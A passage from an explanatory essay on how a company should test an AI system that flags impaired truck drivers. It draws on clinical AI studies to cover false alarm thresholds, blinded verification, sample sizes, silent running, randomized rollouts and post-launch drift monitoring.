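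If the operator instead shut the truck down, and each mistaken shutdown did 20 units of harm, the flag would need a 29 percent chance of being right. The false alarm rate could then be no higher than 0.11 percent, so a system accurate enough for phone calls could be far too inaccurate for shutdowns.

The operators' workload may require a stricter limit. On 100,000 trips a day, a false alarm rate of 2.2 percent means about 2,200 needless calls. If the operators have time for only 500, the limit is 0.5 percent. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* bases its cut-off for hospital alarms on how many the staff can handle.

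### Test drivers nobody suspects

The study should cover every trip the system will watch, or a random sample of them, including noon deliveries when almost nobody is drunk. Unflagged drivers need a breath test too, or the study will have the same partial verification problem as the police records. The test has to come soon after the flag, because BAC falls by roughly 0.015 percentage points an hour. A driver who starts a shift at 0.10 percent will be close to zero seven hours later.

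If testing everyone is impractical, the company can test all flagged drivers and a random tenth of the others, then count each of those others ten times. This estimates the false alarm rate well but sensitivity poorly. Among 100,000 trips, about 56 would be impaired. If the system flags 45 and misses 11, the random tenth will contain about one of the 11 on average. Nearly a third of the time it will contain none, and the sensitivity will appear to be 100 percent. If it contains three, the estimate will be 60 percent. An experiment that gives people alcohol is a better way to measure sensitivity.

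The company must also decide what counts as one case. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested software from the medical records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software updates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the test covered 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When the researchers counted each stay once, using the patient's highest score (or, for patients who developed sepsis, the highest in the eight hours beforehand), 14.5 percent of flagged stays involved sepsis and the AUC was 0.86. When they instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only 4 percent of flags were right and the AUC was 0.62.

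The hourly figures are closer to what hospital staff experience, because alerts reach them one at a time. Many hospitals let staff mute the alerts temporarily. When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours after each flag, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false flags silenced later correct ones. If the truck's operator can also mute a driver's flags, the study of those flags should include muting.

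### Blind the assessors and fix the threshold

A breath tester gives a number, but someone still has to assess whether a flagged driver who reads zero was ill, exhausted or fine. That person shouldn't know that the driver was flagged. A computer can put the flagged drivers and the random sample on a single list, so that neither the person giving the breath test nor the assessor knows why a driver is on it.

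A visible flag could distort the reference standard used to test it. The sepsis study counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, a clinician had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. Clinicians who saw a flag might have ordered both because of it, which would have made the software look more accurate than it was. The hospitals avoided this by hiding the flags from clinical staff.

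The company should also choose the threshold and freeze the software before the study begins. In the 1977 alcohol study, the researchers measured 83 percent accuracy on the same volunteers they had used to set the threshold. If the results suggest a better threshold, the company needs to test it on new drivers.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is a medical standard for reporting these choices. According to a checklist in another study, *AUDIT-AI*, which paraphrases the standard's 40 items, researchers should report whether they chose the cut-off beforehand, whether the people applying the reference standard could see the AI's results, and whether the data reflect the population that the test is for. But STARD-AI covers only what researchers disclose. A study that tested only suspects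 could comply by saying so, so a buyer still has to judge the design.

### Report all four cells

STARD-AI also asks for a table of the test's results against the reference standard, with margins of error. For the sepsis software, counting each stay once, the percentages in the paper imply roughly these numbers:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 3,830 | 4,480 |
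| Not flagged | 399 | 27,072 | 27,471 |
| All stays | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The overall false alarm rate was 12.4 percent, but it was 0.8 percent for patients under 34 and 32.2 percent for those over 69. The oldest group accounted for a quarter of the stays and about 61 percent of the false flags. Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, but flags were correct less often (13.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.9 percent).

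The truck study should also break down its results by BAC, since the San Diego officers did worst just below the legal limit. The company could report the share of drivers flagged at zero, between zero and 0.05 percent, from 0.05 to 0.08, from 0.08 to 0.10, and above 0.10. Anyone could then work out how the system would perform on a road with a different mix of drivers.

### How many people the study needs

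Suppose the system flags none of n sober drivers. If the true false alarm rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system raises no false alarms among 3,000 sober drivers, that shows its false alarm rate is below about 0.1 percent, which is just low enough for shutting down a truck. A single false alarm would raise that upper limit to about 0.16 percent, and the system would fail the test.

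Even a good system will often fail a test this small. If its true false alarm rate is 0.05 percent, half of what the company needs to show, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 drivers without a mistake. A larger study can allow a few mistakes and still show that the rate is below 0.1 percent:

| Sober drivers tested | False alarms allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% |
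|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 79% |

The drivers in the test have to be different people. Suppose the camera misreads the eyes of one driver in 100 on every trip. If the company tests 30 drivers on 100 trips each, there is a 74 percent chance that the camera misreads none of them. The company could then record 3,000 trips without a false alarm even though the true rate is 1 percent.

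A random sample also includes too few people with any particular medical condition that can look like impairment. Among 3,000 American adults, about 11 would have Parkinson's disease. Even if the system flagged none of them, its false alarm rate for people with Parkinson's could be as high as 24 percent. So the company has to deliberately recruit people with such conditions and test them sober. If it tested 150 people with one condition and got no false alarms, it could show that the rate for that condition is below 2 percent, which is enough for phone calls.

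To justify shutdowns, the company would need about 3,000 people with each condition. That is unrealistic for most conditions, which is a good reason not to let a flag shut down a truck without a breath test. The company should report each group separately, because simply adding the extra recruits to the main sample would overrepresent people with medical conditions in the overall rate.

The same formula works for drunk drivers the system misses. If it catches all 300 drunk drivers in a test, it probably misses fewer than 1 percent overall. But finding 300 drunk drivers at a rate of one trip in 1,800 would take about 540,000 breath tests. Strokes at the wheel are even rarer, and researchers can't cause them in volunteers, so the company shouldn't advertise stroke detection until it has recordings of many real strokes.

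### A controlled trial, then silent running

Testing can begin on a closed track, where researchers give volunteers alcohol or a placebo in random order and have them drive at several BACs. Some volunteers should also drive sober after a night without sleep. Researchers can then measure the flag's sensitivity and how the share of flagged drivers changes with BAC. People who can't safely drink alcohol can drive sober to help measure false alarms.

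The next stage is *silent running*, in which the system operates in working trucks and logs its flags without showing them to anyone. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* notes that this stage also shows whether the necessary data arrive reliably and whether there are too many alerts to handle. Anyone whose breath test is over the limit must stop driving, whether or not the system flagged them.

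Systems often do worse at this stage. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested software that searches cancer patients' records for side effects of immunotherapy. On 263 old notes, it scored 0.92 out of 1 for detecting current side effects, on a measure that combines sensitivity with predictive value. During three months of silent running on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72. The second score also covers judgments about the side effect's cause and the doctor's certainty, but the software had scored at least 0.92 on those too on the old notes.

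Silent running is of little use without a reference standard. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 such studies. Most reported statistics such as AUC or predictive value, but far fewer described checking the system's output against the truth at the site. There are no formal guidelines for this stage, but according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, some are being developed by a group that includes McCradden, London and colleagues, who wrote *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025).

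Seeing Machines, the supplier behind the truck system, offers companies a trial with 30 days of recording without alerts, then 60 days with alerts and monitoring. If the system detects fewer drowsy drivers in the second period, the alerts may be working, or the weather or delivery schedule may have changed. The company also can't know how many detections were false unless someone checks them independently.

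### A randomized rollout

Even an accurate flag may not change what people do. The company can test this by showing flags to operators at a randomly chosen half of its customers' depots and withholding them at the rest. The difference in outcomes between the two groups measures what the system and the operators achieve together. Hospitals have run trials of this kind.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested software that estimates a patient's risk from the pattern of nurses' notes and observations, since nurses check more often on patients who worry them. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays in 74 units. In 37 of those units, doctors and nurses saw a green, yellow or red icon for each patient. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55 percent of patients died in the units with the icons, compared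 with 0.95 percent in the others. The risk of an unexpected transfer to intensive care was 25 percent higher with the icons, perhaps because staff noticed problems sooner.

*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in Virginia, a display of patients' changing risk, and found no improvement in outcomes over 10,422 visits to a heart ward. The display was passive, and *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review, distinguishes passive alerts from AI that hospitals build into their workflow. But the CONCERN icon was also passive. It didn't interrupt anyone or come with new rules on how to respond.

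The Virginia software may have been less accurate. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports an AUC of 0.63 to 0.73 for it during development, but AONL's *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition* describes what appears to be the same software as accurate during the trial. These two trials don't show why one display helped and the other didn't, so the truck company shouldn't assume that its flags will help because someone else's did.

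Another problem in the Virginia trial was that staff moved 11 percent of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and sicker patients tended to end up in those beds. A depot manager might likewise give the drivers who worry her the trucks with active flags. Assigning whole depots to one group or the other makes such switches harder. Analysts should count each driver in the group the company first assigned them to.

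Researchers can also randomize individual flags. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, software sent some alerts to a hospital's emergency team and hid others. About 18 percent of patients in each group went to intensive care. This design needs fewer people because it compares only flagged cases, but it requires hiding warnings about specific people who may be in danger.

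Crashes are too rare to use as the outcome, so the company could instead count how many randomly tested trips have a driver over the limit after the operator has had time to act. If flags cut this from one trip in 1,800 to one in 3,600, the company would need about 85,000 tested trips in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 2,000 drivers in each group, each tested once a day, that would take about six weeks, though the company would need more trips if drivers at the same depot behave alike. Frequent testing would itself deter drinking, so the rate would probably fall in both groups and the trial would take longer.

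Researchers should also record what the operators do. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for small early tests on live cases, covers the users, the workflow and safety problems. CONSORT-AI is for larger randomized trials and also calls for an analysis of errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

Agreement between operators is a poor measure of success, because people who rely on the same software will tend to agree even when it is wrong. When Gallifant and colleagues had 17 research staff review notes with and without their software, the software cut the median time from about seven minutes to four and made the reviewers agree much more often. The reviewers also got more answers completely right with the software, but their accuracy in grading severity didn't clearly improve.

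### After the launch

The company should keep giving breath tests to a small random sample of drivers, because the number of flags is a poor guide to what has changed. Suppose the system makes 100,000 trips a day, catches 80 percent of impaired drivers and has a false alarm rate of 1 percent:

| | Flags a day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1,044 | 4% |
| Twice as many drunk drivers | 1,088 | 8% |
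| Twice the false alarm rate | 2,044 | 2% |

The number of flags barely changes when drunk driving doubles, but it can double because of *drift*, a gradual change in the data that makes the system less accurate. New cameras, winter sunglasses or a software update could cause drift. Crash records can also mislead. If operators stop the drivers the system flags, those drivers won't crash, and an analyst might conclude that the flags were false. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns about this kind of feedback.

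Operators should record their reason every time they override a flag. Very few overrides can be a sign of anchoring, and very many can be a sign of alarm fatigue. The company can check for either problem by having someone who doesn't know the operators' decisions review a sample of the flags.

Complaints can reveal repeated false flags on one driver, which have little effect on the overall figures. A driver whom the system wrongly flags every morning will probably complain within a week. Some drivers will worry about their jobs and say nothing, so the company should also count false flags per driver and find out why anyone has several.

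The company also needs to decide in advance when to switch the system off. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a medical AI system if required data are missing or its performance falls outside preset limits. It is unclear whether hospitals do this, because *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor and retire these systems.

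### Cost, intrusion and delay

*AI as an intervention* acknowledges that randomized trials are expensive and recommends silent trials as preparation for them. But skipping the tests can cost more. If a breath test costs $5, testing 20,000 drivers costs $100,000. In a fleet that makes ten million trips a year, a false alarm rate one percentage point higher than expected would mean 100,000 extra calls, or $2.6 million a year at the $26 estimated earlier for a brief check. A rollout can also be cheap if it uses existing data, as the CONCERN trial did with hospital records.

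Testing people nobody suspects is intrusive. Ethics boards let the CONCERN researchers proceed without patients' consent, but a breath test requires the driver to take part, so the company should ask for consent. It can also promise to delete the results and to keep them from managers unless a driver is over the limit. If the company plans to film every driver on every trip, it has a weak case for rejecting an occasional breath test as too intrusive.

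Some drivers will still refuse. If 2 percent of 20,000 drivers refuse, that is 400 people. Only about 11 of the 20,000 are likely to be drunk, and all 11 could be among those who refuse. That would make an estimate of sensitivity unreliable, but it would hardly affect the false alarm rate, which these tests are mainly meant to measure.

The most serious objection is that people die during the delay. If a device could save the 10,158 lives a year that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates, introducing it six months later would eventually mean about 5,000 more deaths. In the CONCERN trial too, going by the raw death rates, about 110 more patients in the comparison units would have survived if their doctors and nurses had seen the icons.

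But nobody knew that in advance, and the Virginia display gave no such benefit. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that hundreds of American hospitals used an earlier version of Epic's sepsis software, yet an outside test at one large center found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospital stays. Bad alerts take staff time away from patients who need it.

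Much of the delay is also avoidable. Carmakers can install the cameras now, run the software silently and switch on the flags by remote update once the results are in, so that cars sold in the meantime already have the system. For the rollout, they could copy the stepped-wedge trial planned in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In this design, every site eventually gets the flags, and chance decides only the order. If a company can't equip all its depots at once, choosing the order by lottery doesn't increase the average wait.
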